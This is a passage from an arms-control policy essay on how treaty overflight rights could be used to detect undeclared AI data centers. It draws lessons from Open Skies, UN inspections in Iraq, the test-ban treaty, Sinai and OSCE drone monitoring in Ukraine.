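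SWP replied that the flights were valuable for two reasons unrelated to image quality. First, most parties had no reconnaissance satellites, and the flights gave them their own images, so they didn't have to rely on what an ally chose to share. Spitzer names the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Turkey and Ukraine as countries that valued the images for this reason. Second, both sides collected the images together, so neither could dismiss them as fakes.

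Commercial satellites have weakened the argument about access. Any government can now buy sharp daylight images, and HotSat-1's 3.5 m thermal resolution was far better than the several tens of meters that Spitzer gave for commercial satellites in 2018. But a customer depends on the seller and the seller's government. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government program. A treaty right to fly is harder for a third country to cut off, though a small state may have to borrow an aircraft to use it.

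The argument about proof has held up better. A government that relies on its own satellites may be unwilling to publish its best images, and an accused state can always question where those images came from. Under Open Skies, the accused state has watched the sensors operate and holds an original or a copy of the same images.

However, joint custody can only settle disputes about what the camera recorded. If the two sides disagreed about what a building was for, the Open Skies Treaty would not give the observers the right to land and look inside.

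## Overflight imposed by mandate or tied to an inspection

Under mandated access, an outside authority requires a state to accept flights, whether or not it would otherwise agree to them. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to admit United Nations inspectors, who flew over the country from 1991 to 1998 without giving Iraq any flights in return.

Access tied to an inspection is narrower because other parties must first suspect a particular breach, and the flights may cover only the area under inspection. Under a quota like the one in the Open Skies Treaty, a state can fly over others without suspecting a breach, but it has to accept flights over its own territory in return. Two hostile governments can also let an outsider fly over the land between them, as Egypt and Israel did in the 1970s.

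### The mandate over Iraq

The UN Security Council made a formal cease-fire conditional on Iraq accepting Resolution 687, which it did on April 6, 1991. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. It also created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise the disarmament, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program.

Resolution 687 provided for inspections on the ground but did not mention flights. An American U-2 flew its first mission for UNSCOM on August 12, 1991, and Iraq protested. Three days later, in Resolution 707, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq allow airplane and helicopter flights throughout the country "without interference of any kind". In October, Resolution 715 made UNSCOM responsible for designating more places to inspect and fly over. Iraq therefore had no legal right to choose the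 sites, limit the number of flights or reject a sensor.

By December 1998, UNSCOM was using U-2s at high altitude, a French Mirage IV at medium altitude and helicopters close to the ground. The fullest flight totals come from an Iraqi complaint, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, which lists 434 U-2 sorties lasting 1,799 hours, 2,785 hours of helicopter surveillance and 1,906 sites. Iraq had a reason to make the flights look excessive, but the numbers are plausible. If the count runs to the end of 1998, the U-2s flew about 59 times a year. Per square kilometer, that is about 55 times the rate the Open Skies quota allowed over Russia and Belarus.

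### What the images were for

UNMOVIC, which succeeded UNSCOM in 1999, later described both bodies' work in *Observations and Lessons Learned*. Inspectors used overhead images to plan their visits and to work out a site's layout and dimensions, whether it was active, and what particular buildings might be for. Helicopters supplied much of the most detailed imagery. In training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory, an inspector recalls that U-2 pictures helped even before return visits.

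Helicopters also carried the inspectors. A lack of transport had confined teams without helicopters to the Baghdad area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Begins Air Searches for Iraqi Scuds* (1991). Helicopters let inspectors search remote areas for missiles and land at a suspected site by surprise.

The best example of cueing in Iraq came before the U-2 flights began. In June 1991, governments gave inspectors information from overhead images about an army barracks where Iraq was hiding uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq obstructed the inspectors' access, then fired warning shots when they tried to intercept the vehicles carrying the equipment away. Inspectors later seized the equipment and supervised its destruction. The images had identified the right barracks, but the equipment would probably have disappeared if inspectors had not been there to see it leave.

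### How Iraq obstructed the flights and why it gave way

The table draws mainly on a chronology from the United Nations.

| Date | What Iraq did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters | The Council demanded access, and President Bush threatened to send fighter escorts | Helicopter searches began on October 3 |
| April 1992 | Called for an end to surveillance flights and hinted that the pilot might be in danger | The Council reaffirmed the right to fly | Iraq said it planned no military action against the flights |
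| January 1993 | Barred UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country | The Council warned of "serious consequences", and American, British and French forces attacked | Iraq let flights resume on January 19 |
| June 1997 | Interfered with helicopters and endangered their crews | The Council deplored the incidents | Another incident followed in September |
| October–November 1997 | Demanded withdrawal of the U-2 and expelled American inspectors | The Council imposed a travel ban on responsible officials, and diplomats negotiated | The U-2 kept flying, and the inspectors returned |
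| November 2002–February 2003 | Refused to guarantee the U-2's safety | The United States prepared to invade | Iraq accepted the flights on February 10 |

Iraq gave way most clearly when it faced an attack. A Council statement was enough in April 1992, but the Gulf War had ended only a year earlier. The June 1997 statement achieved much less. On September 13, vehicles were moving inside a site that Iraq had declared "sensitive", although they were supposed to stay where they were until the inspection. When an inspector in a UN helicopter tried to photograph them, an Iraqi officer on board manhandled the inspector.

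Air strikes seem to have restored access in January 1993, but Iraq's flight ban alone might not have led to an attack. The attackers were also responding to Iraq's entry into the demilitarized zone on the Kuwaiti border and its increased military activity in the no-fly zones. UNMOVIC concluded that inspections depended on military, political and economic pressure, especially from the Security Council's permanent members, and that Iraq exploited their disagreements.

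The dispute over the U-2 was partly about who owned it. Iraq called it a spy plane and wanted other countries' aircraft to replace it. UNSCOM agreed to add French flights but kept the U-2, according to the British Iraq Inquiry. In November 1997, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, postponed two U-2 flights at the Secretary-General's request while UN envoys were in Baghdad. The flights then went ahead, even though Iraq had threatened to shoot the planes down, according to the Acronym Institute.

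Iraq's suspicion had some basis. The United States supplied the U-2 free of charge, and governments also provided UNSCOM's satellite images, already interpreted. UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that this dependence had compromised UNSCOM. It therefore bought commercial satellite images, which by 2003 had a resolution of 60 cm, and hired most of its staff itself, although it still borrowed the U-2. UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003) reports that a spokesman told UN Radio the planes carried UN insignia and followed the inspectors' directions.

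Iraq also negotiated limits on the inspectors' rights on the ground. In 1996, UNSCOM accepted special procedures for "sensitive" sites, and in February 1998 the Secretary-General agreed to other procedures for eight presidential sites. *Verifying Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) lists among the lessons of Iraq that inspectors can rarely recover rights they have given away. As the helicopter incident illustrates, inspectors who have to wait outside a site need to see what leaves it, so a concession on the ground makes them more dependent on aerial observation.

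Military force could also end the flights. UNSCOM suspended all air surveillance on December 15, 1998, according to its *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999). The United States and Britain began bombing Iraq the next day, and UNSCOM never returned.

In November 2002, the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". It granted inspectors unrestricted use of airplanes, helicopters and drones, and let them freeze all movement on the ground and in the air around a site. Even with this more explicit right, inspectors could not use the U-2 immediately. Iraq said it could not guarantee the aircraft's safety while American and British planes patrolled the no-fly zones, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Approves Use of Surveillance Planes to Aid Inspectors* (2003). Inspections ran from November 27, 2002, to March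 18, 2003, just before the invasion, but the U-2 did not fly its first mission until February 17, so it was unavailable for nearly three-quarters of that period.

### What the flights could not settle

In a January 1999 review of its work, circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during its first four years. The flights ran for nearly all of that period.

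Iraq's main factory for biological weapons agents, Al-Hakam, is the closest parallel to a disguised data center. The plant stood in the open, and inspectors had visited it in 1991, but Iraq presented it as an animal-feed factory. UNSCOM exposed the weapons program mainly by tracing imports of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals and laboratories could need, and on July 1, 1995 it admitted having an offensive biological program. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm, where it said he had hidden them. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam in 1996. Sales and delivery records for AI chips could provide similar evidence of a disguised data center, which photographs of the building could not.

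Inspectors had similar trouble with objects that Iraq had buried or moved. On December 6, 1998, a team visited two sites where Iraqi officers said they had hidden missile warheads in pits before destroying them in 1991. The team marked the pits and interviewed the officers, and a helicopter crew photographed the sites, but UNSCOM still could not reconcile the evidence with Iraq's account. The warheads had been gone for seven years, so even perfect photographs could not have shown how many there had been.

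Flights also could not establish that Iraq had nothing left to hide. In 1993, a team searched for 35 days with ground-penetrating radar and other sensors on helicopters and found no undeclared weapons. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991, so at least some of the searches failed because there was nothing to find. UNMOVIC warned that requiring a state to prove a negative leads to "unending inspections".

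UNMOVIC nevertheless judges that the monitoring system as a whole deterred Iraq. It reports that Iraq halted some concealed missile projects once regular monitoring began, and resumed prohibited missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away. Monitoring combined flights with cameras, import controls and ground visits, so it is impossible to tell from this record how much the flights contributed.

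### Flights under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It would let any party request an inspection after a suspicious event, usually a tremor detected by a global network of seismic stations. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection. If the Council thought a request was frivolous or abusive, it could make the party that made it pay for the preparations and suspend that party's right to request another.

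The protocol, reproduced in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), limits the inspection to a continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometers, with no two points more than 50 km apart. The maximum area is about one ten-thousandth the size of China. An inspection may last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension.

Inspectors have the right to one overflight, which should take place as soon as practicable. They may use it to get to know the area, choose places to visit on the ground and collect evidence. Anything beyond that needs the inspected state's agreement.

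| | First overflight | Additional overflights |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Automatic once the inspection is under way | Inspected state must agree |
| Time over the area | 12 hours at most | No fixed limit |
| Equipment | Binoculars, position finders, video cameras, hand-held still cameras | The same, plus infrared and other multispectral cameras, gamma-ray detectors and magnetic sensors |

Twelve hours is more than enough for the first flight, because a helicopter flying at 150 km/h and photographing a strip 1 km wide could cover the whole area in less than seven. The aircraft must also stay within 1,500 m of the ground. At that height, a 5 cm lens can resolve details of about 2 cm according to the diffraction formula, compared with the 30 cm limit under Open Skies.

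But inspectors may take an infrared camera on a flight only with the inspected state's consent, and this is the instrument that would matter most at a data center. From 1,500 m, a thermal camera with the same size of lens could resolve about 40 cm, enough to pick out individual warm outlets. The protocol allows infrared measurements from the first day, and inspectors could use the camera on the ground without that consent, but walls and fences might block the view.

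The inspected state may also restrict flights over sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. It may limit the altitude, the number of passes, circling, hovering, the type of aircraft, the number of inspectors on board and the kinds of measurement. In exceptional cases, and with reasonable justification, it may forbid flights over such a site. If the inspectors object that this prevents them from doing their job, the state must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of checking. It may also supply the aircraft and crew, put two representatives on board and keep photographs that show unrelated sensitive sites.

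On the ground, the state may close up to 50 square kilometers in separate sites of no more than 4 square kilometers each. One such site could hold 40 data centers with the footprint announced for Ajman. Inspectors may look at open areas from the boundary and can ask to enter if they show they cannot do the work from outside. They generally cannot enter buildings until a later phase of the inspection, and even then the state has the final say on access.

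According to an American analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, the negotiators defined the right to fly carefully because many states were sensitive about overflight. Restricting infrared hinders a test-ban inspection less than it would hinder a search for data centers. Inspectors looking for a nuclear test also have seismic sensors and can sample radioactive gas, and a seismic signal has already given them a rough location. Switching on a data center produces no comparable signal.

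Evidence of a nuclear test also lasts longer. The treaty's director-general must tell the accused state about an inspection request within six hours, but inspectors have six days to arrive and up to three more to start work. An underground explosion leaves a cavity, broken rock and radioactive gases, some of which remain detectable for weeks. Nine days would be ample time to remove a data center's servers, though a first flight with ordinary cameras could still record the cooling plant.

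The treaty organization tested its methods in a large field exercise in Jordan from November 3 to December 9, 2014. Inspectors searched an area of almost 1,000 square kilometers near the Dead Sea for signs of a simulated nuclear test by a fictional state. They used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty permits, including visual observation, gamma-ray measurements and infrared imaging from helicopters. The exercise is good evidence that a team can bring these instruments to a remote area and use them together, but weaker evidence about access, because Jordan had invited the inspectors and the people acting for the fictional state had no real secrets to protect.

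No one has carried out a real inspection, because the treaty is not in force. It cannot take effect until all 44 states listed in its annex ratify it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China.

### American flights over Sinai

After their war in October 1973, Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their armies in the Sinai desert, and both accepted American reconnaissance flights over the area from 1974. A second agreement, in September 1975, normally required a flight every seven to ten days, or about 36 to 52 a year. Either government, or the UN peacekeeping force between them, could ask for an earlier flight. The United States gave the results to both governments and the UN force, so each side knew the other had received the same information.

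The 1975 agreement limited each side to 75 tanks, 72 artillery pieces and 8,000 troops in a defined zone. The flights suited the task of checking these limits because tanks and guns are fairly easy to count in an open desert, and the observers knew where to look. American civilians also ran ground sensors near the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes through the mountains.

Egypt and Israel had reasons to keep the flights going, since each feared a surprise attack and wanted American support. A country hiding chips would have less reason to cooperate. The Sinai flights therefore suggest that a trusted outsider can reassure two governments that want an agreement to last, but they are weaker evidence that it can catch a government that has decided to cheat.

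### OSCE drones over Ukraine

The OSCE sent an unarmed monitoring mission to Ukraine in March 2014, after all its member states, including Ukraine and Russia, agreed to the mandate. From October 2014 the mission flew long-range drones over eastern Ukraine, on both sides of the line between government forces and Russian-backed separatists. In February 2015, a cease-fire agreement signed at Minsk explicitly provided for monitoring with drones.

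The drones could see what ground patrols had missed or could not reach. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *OSCE drone downed after it spotted Russian military movement by night*, they recorded convoys traveling at night on dirt roads to and from the Russian border, where there was no official crossing. On October 27, 2018, one drone encountered jamming while watching a convoy and a surface-to-air missile system, and the mission lost it. The group concedes there is no proof that anyone brought it down deliberately.

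Other incidents were easier to interpret. One drone recorded the trail of a missile and then a surface-to-air missile system about 2 km away, and the OSCE reported the incident as firing in the drone's direction. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission concerned about attacks on its drones in Donbas* reports that after the mission lost two long-range drones, its deputy head, Alexander Hug, called the shootings a direct attack on the OSCE's mandate. But some losses were accidents, such as one the OSCE attributed to an overheating engine.

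Jamming became much worse in the spring of 2021. The drones navigated by GPS, whose signals are so weak at ground level that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. On April 6, interference prevented a take-off for the first time, according to the OSCE (2021). It forced emergency landings that damaged two drones, one on April 23 and the other on May 17. On June 29, jamming destroyed a third drone as it tried to land at the mission's own base.

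These incidents do not give an overall loss rate because they leave out normal flights. Ukrainian officers claimed a much higher rate of jamming, saying that Russian-backed forces had disrupted almost every long-range drone after take-off in April and May, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The officers belonged to one side of the conflict, but the OSCE also reported frequent interference near the base.

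The mission had announced the May 17 flight in advance, but the notice did not protect it. The base was in government-controlled territory, yet radio interference can cross a front line. A state hiding a data center could use the same kind of interference to disrupt a flight without formally refusing it. It could blame an army exercise or criminals, and the observers would have to find the transmitter before they could accuse anyone.

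### Consent and refusal compared

| Case | Who consented | Who flew | What started a flight | What followed a refusal or obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Iraq, as a condition of the cease-fire | UN inspectors, with aircraft from several governments | The inspectors' decision | Condemnation, sanctions and sometimes air strikes |
| Test-ban treaty | Each party on joining, and again for infrared flights | Inspectors, possibly in the inspected state's aircraft | An approved inspection of a suspicious event | Parties could recommend collective measures or turn to the UN |
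| Sinai | Egypt and Israel | The United States | A regular schedule or a request | The side refusing would have risked American support |
| Ukraine | Ukraine and all other OSCE members, including Russia | The OSCE mission | Routine monitoring | Public reports, but no automatic penalty |

The Iraqi mandate gave inspectors the strongest rights, but nobody could impose one like it on the states with the most AI chips. The United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto any binding resolution against themselves. Russia, Britain and France have the same power. A mandate could be useful against a smaller state that hosts undeclared chips, if none of the five permanent members wanted to protect that state. UNMOVIC considered Iraq's "go anywhere" inspections an unlikely model for the future.

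Under the test-ban treaty, states agree to inspections before anyone has accused them, so refusing one would violate the treaty. But the treaty allows the inspected state to keep infrared cameras off the aircraft, so refusing the cameras would be only weak evidence of cheating.

Who operates the aircraft affects how easily a state can discredit the results. Egypt and Israel both accepted American crews, while Iraq objected to the U-2 on the grounds that it was American-owned. The test-ban protocol bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, but the accused state can keep the observer off the aircraft.

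The OSCE mission had the broadest consent but the weakest means of dealing with obstruction. It could publish what happened to its drones, but any OSCE member could end the mission by refusing to renew its mandate. Russia did so after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the mandate expired on March 31, 2022.

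## What an overflight right in an AI agreement would have to contain

The most detailed draft treaty on AI lists aerial observation among the ways its parties may check on each other, but its article on monitoring does not give them the right to enter each other's airspace. A workable clause would have to grant that right and set its terms, especially how much notice the observed state gets and what happens if it refuses a flight.

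### Existing proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines national technical means to include "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities". Under Article X, each party is to use these means in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", and the other parties may not interfere with them or deliberately hide from them. Article II of the companion draft to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same list.

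The drafters borrowed this formula from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whose parties relied mainly on satellites. A satellite always meets the legal condition. An aircraft inside foreign airspace meets it only if the state below has consented, so the clause protects only flights that something else already permits. A government that wanted to turn an aircraft away could plausibly argue that signing the agreement did not amount to consent. The Chicago Convention requires foreign military aircraft to follow the terms of their authorization, and Article X sets no airfields, notice period, routes or number of flights.

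The draft's appendix on finding chips treats satellites and aircraft as one method and says it offers "continuous, non-intrusive monitoring". This describes satellites better than aircraft, because aircraft have to land and governments tend to find them very intrusive. The appendix rates the method as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above and somewhat useful at 1,000, and gives it no rating at 100. It also proposes that aircraft watch for suspicious activity on the agreement's first day, while inspectors travel to the large data centers to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. Each government could fly these patrols over its own territory without foreign permission, but other governments would have to trust its reports.

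Other proposals provide less detail. Baker and colleagues list aerial images as a supplement that works best alongside inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey also lists *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), as including aerial surveillance. However, the survey records only whether a proposal names a method, not how anyone would get access. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral from cooperative verification, and an authorized flight is cooperative, although the Scher draft groups it with satellites.

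Texts from 2026 focus on inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish disarmament research center, used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties to explore a three-layer inspection regime for AI. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its current draft, the United States and China must still both agree to any challenge inspection, a ground visit to a suspected site.

### Who flies, and with what

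Under the Scher draft, the United States and China would verify compliance independently, so each would probably want its own aircraft and crews. Most other states could not afford them. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post announcing another treaty proposal, suggests that an international institution could conduct inspections to reduce suspicion between states. The same reasoning applies to flights, as Iraq's complaints about the American U-2 illustrate. The draft's Coalition Technical Body could operate a shared fleet, but the United States and China oversee that body and can veto its decisions. A smaller state might therefore still see the shared aircraft as American and Chinese spy planes.

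Who owns the aircraft matters less than who authorizes each flight. If the draft's Executive Council had to approve every mission, either great power could veto flights over its own territory. An annual quota of flights that each party can use without approval, as under Open Skies, avoids this problem. Parties could then fly the missions themselves or ask the technical body to fly for them.

The clause should permit thermal cameras from the first day, including at night. It should also set a performance standard, because the Open Skies parties stalled over approving individual instruments. Before takeoff, both sides could test a camera on a heated panel of known size and temperature at the airfield. If the image met the agreed limits, the camera could fly without further approval from any government. The clause should also ban radio receivers beyond those needed for navigation and safety.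 This would address one of the host's more reasonable fears, that the aircraft could record military communications, and finding chillers doesn't require those receivers.

Drones need separate terms. The host can't put an escort on board, but it could place one beside the operator and inspect the drone before launch. Each party would also have to exempt authorized observers from its own drone laws, or a rule like Beijing's could block a flight that the treaty allows. Given the OSCE's experience in Ukraine, the clause should require the host to keep navigation signals free of interference along the route. If jamming ended a flight, the host would have to allow the observers another one promptly.

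### Closed areas and secrets

The *Open Skies Treaty* is meant to allow observation of "all the territories of States Parties". An AI agreement would need equally broad coverage, because even a small exempt area could hide a very large data center. At the density planned for the Ajman site, one square kilometer could hold 1,000 MW of computing, enough for at least 500,000 H100s.

Governments would still want to protect military bases, so the clause could limit the detail an aircraft records over them. A thermal image with 5 m cells would blur the shape of an antenna or a missile but still show the cooling plant of a 10 MW data center. Commercial satellites already take sharper thermal images, so the host would reveal little new information, and the observers would gain little beyond a choice of time and the ability to fly below cloud. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure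 away from sensitive sites where possible. If governments did this, a large unexplained heat source on a military base would be more suspicious.

Route changes create a similar loophole. The clause could let the host delay a flight for bad weather or a real hazard on the ground, if it offers a new time within, say, 24 hours and the flight doesn't count against the quota. Maps with agreed coordinates would prevent disputes like the one over Georgia's border. A third party should decide whether a stated hazard is real, since the observers would otherwise have to accept the host's word.

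The images are sensitive even if they show no military site. A thermal survey of a country's industry reveals which factories are running, and in a war it could help an enemy choose targets. Under the Scher draft, the technical body passes everything it collects, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A third state that admitted the body's aircraft would therefore give both powers such a survey.

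Observers could instead process the recordings on a sealed computer that both sides had checked, and release only the images of buildings that resemble undeclared data centers. That protects more secrets, but it relies on software to recognize a disguised site. If the computer deleted everything else, nobody could re-examine the recordings after a tip. A better compromise is to keep the full recordings in an archive that neither side can open alone, and let an arbiter release the relevant part in a dispute. The host should hold its own copy of anything the observers use as evidence, so that it can't easily dismiss the images as forgeries.

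### Notice and shutdown

An operator can stop its chips in minutes, and the cooling outlets lose most of their extra warmth within hours. The cooling plant is much harder to remove, because each large chiller weighs several tonnes and is connected to pipes and power cables. An aircraft that arrives after several days' notice can still photograph the plant, but a thermal camera may show no extra warmth.

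Each shutdown costs the operator computing time. If it stops for *w* days around each of *q* flights a year, the share of its running time that it loses is at most

q × w ÷ 365

If an operator shut down for four days for each of twelve flights a year, it would lose 48 days, or 13 percent of the year. It would lose less if flights close together shared a shutdown. The operator could make up for the full loss by installing 15 percent more chips or by letting a 100-day training run take 115 days. A state that had already paid for a secret data center would probably accept either.

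The length of a shutdown depends on how precisely the operator can predict when the flight will happen, not on how early it is notified. An operator told a month ahead that a flight will come at ten o'clock on a given morning has to shut down for a few hours, while one told a day ahead that a flight will come at some point in the following four days has to shut down for all four. Knowing where the aircraft is going also reduces downtime, because only sites in that region have to stop. The table assumes twelve flights a year and ten regions that observers visit equally often.

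| What the operator learns in time to shut down | Shutdowns a year, on average | Length of each | Running time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-day window, but not the region | 12 | 4 days | 13% |
| A four-day window and the region | 1.2 | 4 days | 1.3% |
| The day, but not the region | 12 | 1 day | 3.3% |
| The day and the region | 1.2 | 1 day | 0.3% |

If observers name the region in advance, an operator that shuts down to avoid detection loses nine-tenths less running time. Observers who must give notice should therefore announce a window of several days and keep the route secret for as long as safety permits. The day's warning of the route given under Open Skies is too long. More flights would also help. With four-day windows and no advance notice of the region, an operator would lose half its running time to 46 flights a year.

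Observers could give less warning by keeping aircraft in the country permanently, so that nobody has to announce their arrival, and by filing each route shortly before takeoff. The host's air traffic controllers would still see the aircraft coming. An aircraft flying at 700 km/h would take two hours to reach a site 1,400 km from its airfield. A government running a secret site could warn it automatically, and two hours might be enough for the smaller outlets to cool. Short notice therefore works best near the aircraft's base, or against a company that is hiding chips from its own government and gets no warning.

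Repeated shutdowns could also expose a site. A thermal satellite might find a building warm on ordinary nights and cold during every announced flight, and the building's electricity records might show the same pattern. If an ordinary factory has a one-in-ten chance of being idle during any flight window, and its idle periods are independent, the chance that it is idle during all of six windows is one in a million. Holidays and shortages can close many real factories at once, and a government might falsify the meter data. Observers should still compare the records from before and after a flight, because a site that cools down whenever a flight is announced is more suspicious than one that stays warm.

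The number of flights needed depends on how much undetected cheating a government will tolerate, so the formula can't determine it. The superpowers faced the same problem in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks describes both figures as political judgments about acceptable uncertainty, not numbers supplied by seismologists. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

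### From a flight to an inspection

Even a good thermal image of a supposed warehouse only justifies a closer look. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any party may request a challenge inspection on credible information, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The draft models the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it.

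Flights would be much more useful under the chemical weapons rule. If a veto remained, the clause could at least remove it in a defined case, such as when a thermal image and an independent source, like a shipping record, both pointed to the same building. Requiring two sources would also reduce false alarms, which matters because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory.

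Asking the host for an explanation first would avoid some inspections but give a cheater time to remove hardware. The draft allows a party five days to clarify a concern. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and even that could be long enough to remove the servers. If a crew of two needs half an hour to disconnect and load a server with eight H100s, 26 crews could empty a hall of 10,000 chips in that time.

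The draft lets officials watch the site and search departing people and vehicles during those 24 hours, but it doesn't specify whether they may watch from the air. The overflight clause should include this right. Aircraft or drones would need permission to fly at night, and to circle and follow a truck, both of which the Open Skies rules prevented. These flights might be the most valuable in the regime, because the observers would already know where to look and the operator could not clear the building unseen.

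### Flights alongside inspectors

Overflights would add little if any state willing to admit foreign aircraft would also admit inspectors, who can see the chips themselves. History gives some reason to doubt that a state accepting one would accept the other. The first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on national technical means alone, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes this to Soviet objections to on-site inspection. But these treaties are weak evidence that states will accept aircraft more readily than inspectors, because Moscow had no way to exclude satellites and never invited American reconnaissance planes.

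In a post about covert projects, a researcher at MIRI argues that governments would accept fairly invasive verification if they shared the institute's view of the danger from AI. If that is right, a state that signed a strict AI agreement might well admit both inspectors and surveillance aircraft. Inspections would not make overflights redundant, because inspectors have to know which buildings to enter.

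Suppose 1,000 sites, about the upper limit of Parshall's estimate for the United States, use enough electricity to mask a cluster of 2,048 H100s, and one of them hides such a cluster. Twenty random inspections would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If flights cut the list to 40 sites and had an 80 percent chance of keeping the right one on it, the same 20 inspections would have a 40 percent chance. An aircraft photographing ten sites a day would cover all 1,000 in 100 days, while inspectors limited to 20 visits a year would need 50 years.

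Flights would probably also be cheaper per site. Six inspectors spending two days at each of 1,000 sites would use 12,000 working days. A crew of four flying for 100 days would use 400, although analysts, maintenance and the aircraft itself would add a good deal to the cost. Honest businesses would benefit too, since a flight doesn't interrupt their work or show anyone the inside of their buildings.

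The IAEA already relies routinely on satellite images to check what governments have declared and to plan its visits, as Wasil and colleagues note. An AI agreement would use them the same way, so satellites weaken the case for flights more than inspectors do. Aircraft have to provide what satellites can't, mainly finer thermal images, freedom to choose when to observe a site, and continuous watch over it while inspectors are on their way.

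The skeptic is right that flights would help little with the smallest sites. The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape even a serious effort to find existing chips. If each site held 1,000 chips, there would be 10 to 500 sites, and flights could help inspectors choose among the candidates. With only 16 chips per site, there would be 625 to about 31,000 sites, and flights would help with almost none of them.

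### What a refusal proves

Baker and colleagues observe that a party breaking the rules might refuse to cooperate with verification. The other parties could then presume a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural rule is easier to defend because a state that has promised to admit a flight breaks the agreement by turning it away without a permitted reason, whatever lies under the route.

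Presuming that a state is hiding chips because it refused an overflight means assuming that a state with no hidden chips would have let the aircraft in. Honest governments can have several reasons to refuse. They may be protecting an unrelated military secret, and War on the Rocks notes that the inspections proposed for the nuclear test ban would have created opportunities for espionage as well as assurance. A government in the middle of a war or an internal crisis may be unable to keep the aircraft safe. Because the Scher draft permits military action against AI hardware as a last resort, a state could also reasonably worry that the overflight images would help someone plan an attack.

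Two North Korean cases show that a state may resist inspection whether or not it is hiding a violation. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites near Yongbyon that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in April the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The agency had evidence besides the refusal, because its samples had already contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. Five years later North Korea resisted a visit to Kumchang-ri, but the tunnels there turned out to be empty.

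Suppose observers think there is a 5 percent chance that a state is hiding a large site, and that a cheater is three times as likely as an honest state to refuse a given flight. One refusal raises the probability to 14 percent, a second to 32 percent and a third to 59 percent. These figures hold only if the refusals are independent. A government protecting one secret submarine base will refuse every flight over it, so its third refusal adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Refusals in unrelated places are more informative, and so is a refusal right after a tip about a particular building.

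Even a 59 percent chance of guilt would leave a 41 percent chance that the state was innocent. Those odds might justify an inspection or a halt to chip deliveries, but they would be poor grounds for bombing a building. The distinction matters because the MIRI researcher imagines "verification at gunpoint", in which governments threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a state that can't prove its compliance.

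The clause can make refusals more informative by giving honest states another way to show that they are complying. A state that didn't want an aircraft over its submarine base could let two inspectors walk through the one warm building beside it, or accept a flight with a coarser camera. An honest state would usually have an alternative that revealed less than the original flight. If a state refused every alternative, military secrecy would no longer explain the refusal very well, and the presumption of a violation would be much stronger. The test-ban treaty includes a similar duty to offer another way of checking, but it doesn't specify what the other parties should conclude if a state offers nothing useful.

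### States outside the agreement

A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't accepted it, so a non-party wouldn't owe observers access or an explanation. The *Open Skies Treaty* states that its regime is "without prejudice to States not participating in it". The Scher draft encourages, but doesn't require, its parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. Without access to those countries' airspace, parties would have to rely on satellites, informants, trade records and flights outside the border. A non-party's refusal to allow overflights would reveal almost nothing, as is the case with any state's refusal today.

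The parties could offer something in return for overflight rights. Scher and colleagues propose denying AI chips to non-parties and offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes as an incentive to join. A state that rejected the full treaty might still agree to flights in exchange for supervised use of some chips. This would work best with states that depend on imported chips. A state that could make or smuggle enough chips would have little reason to accept, and observers would most want to search that state.

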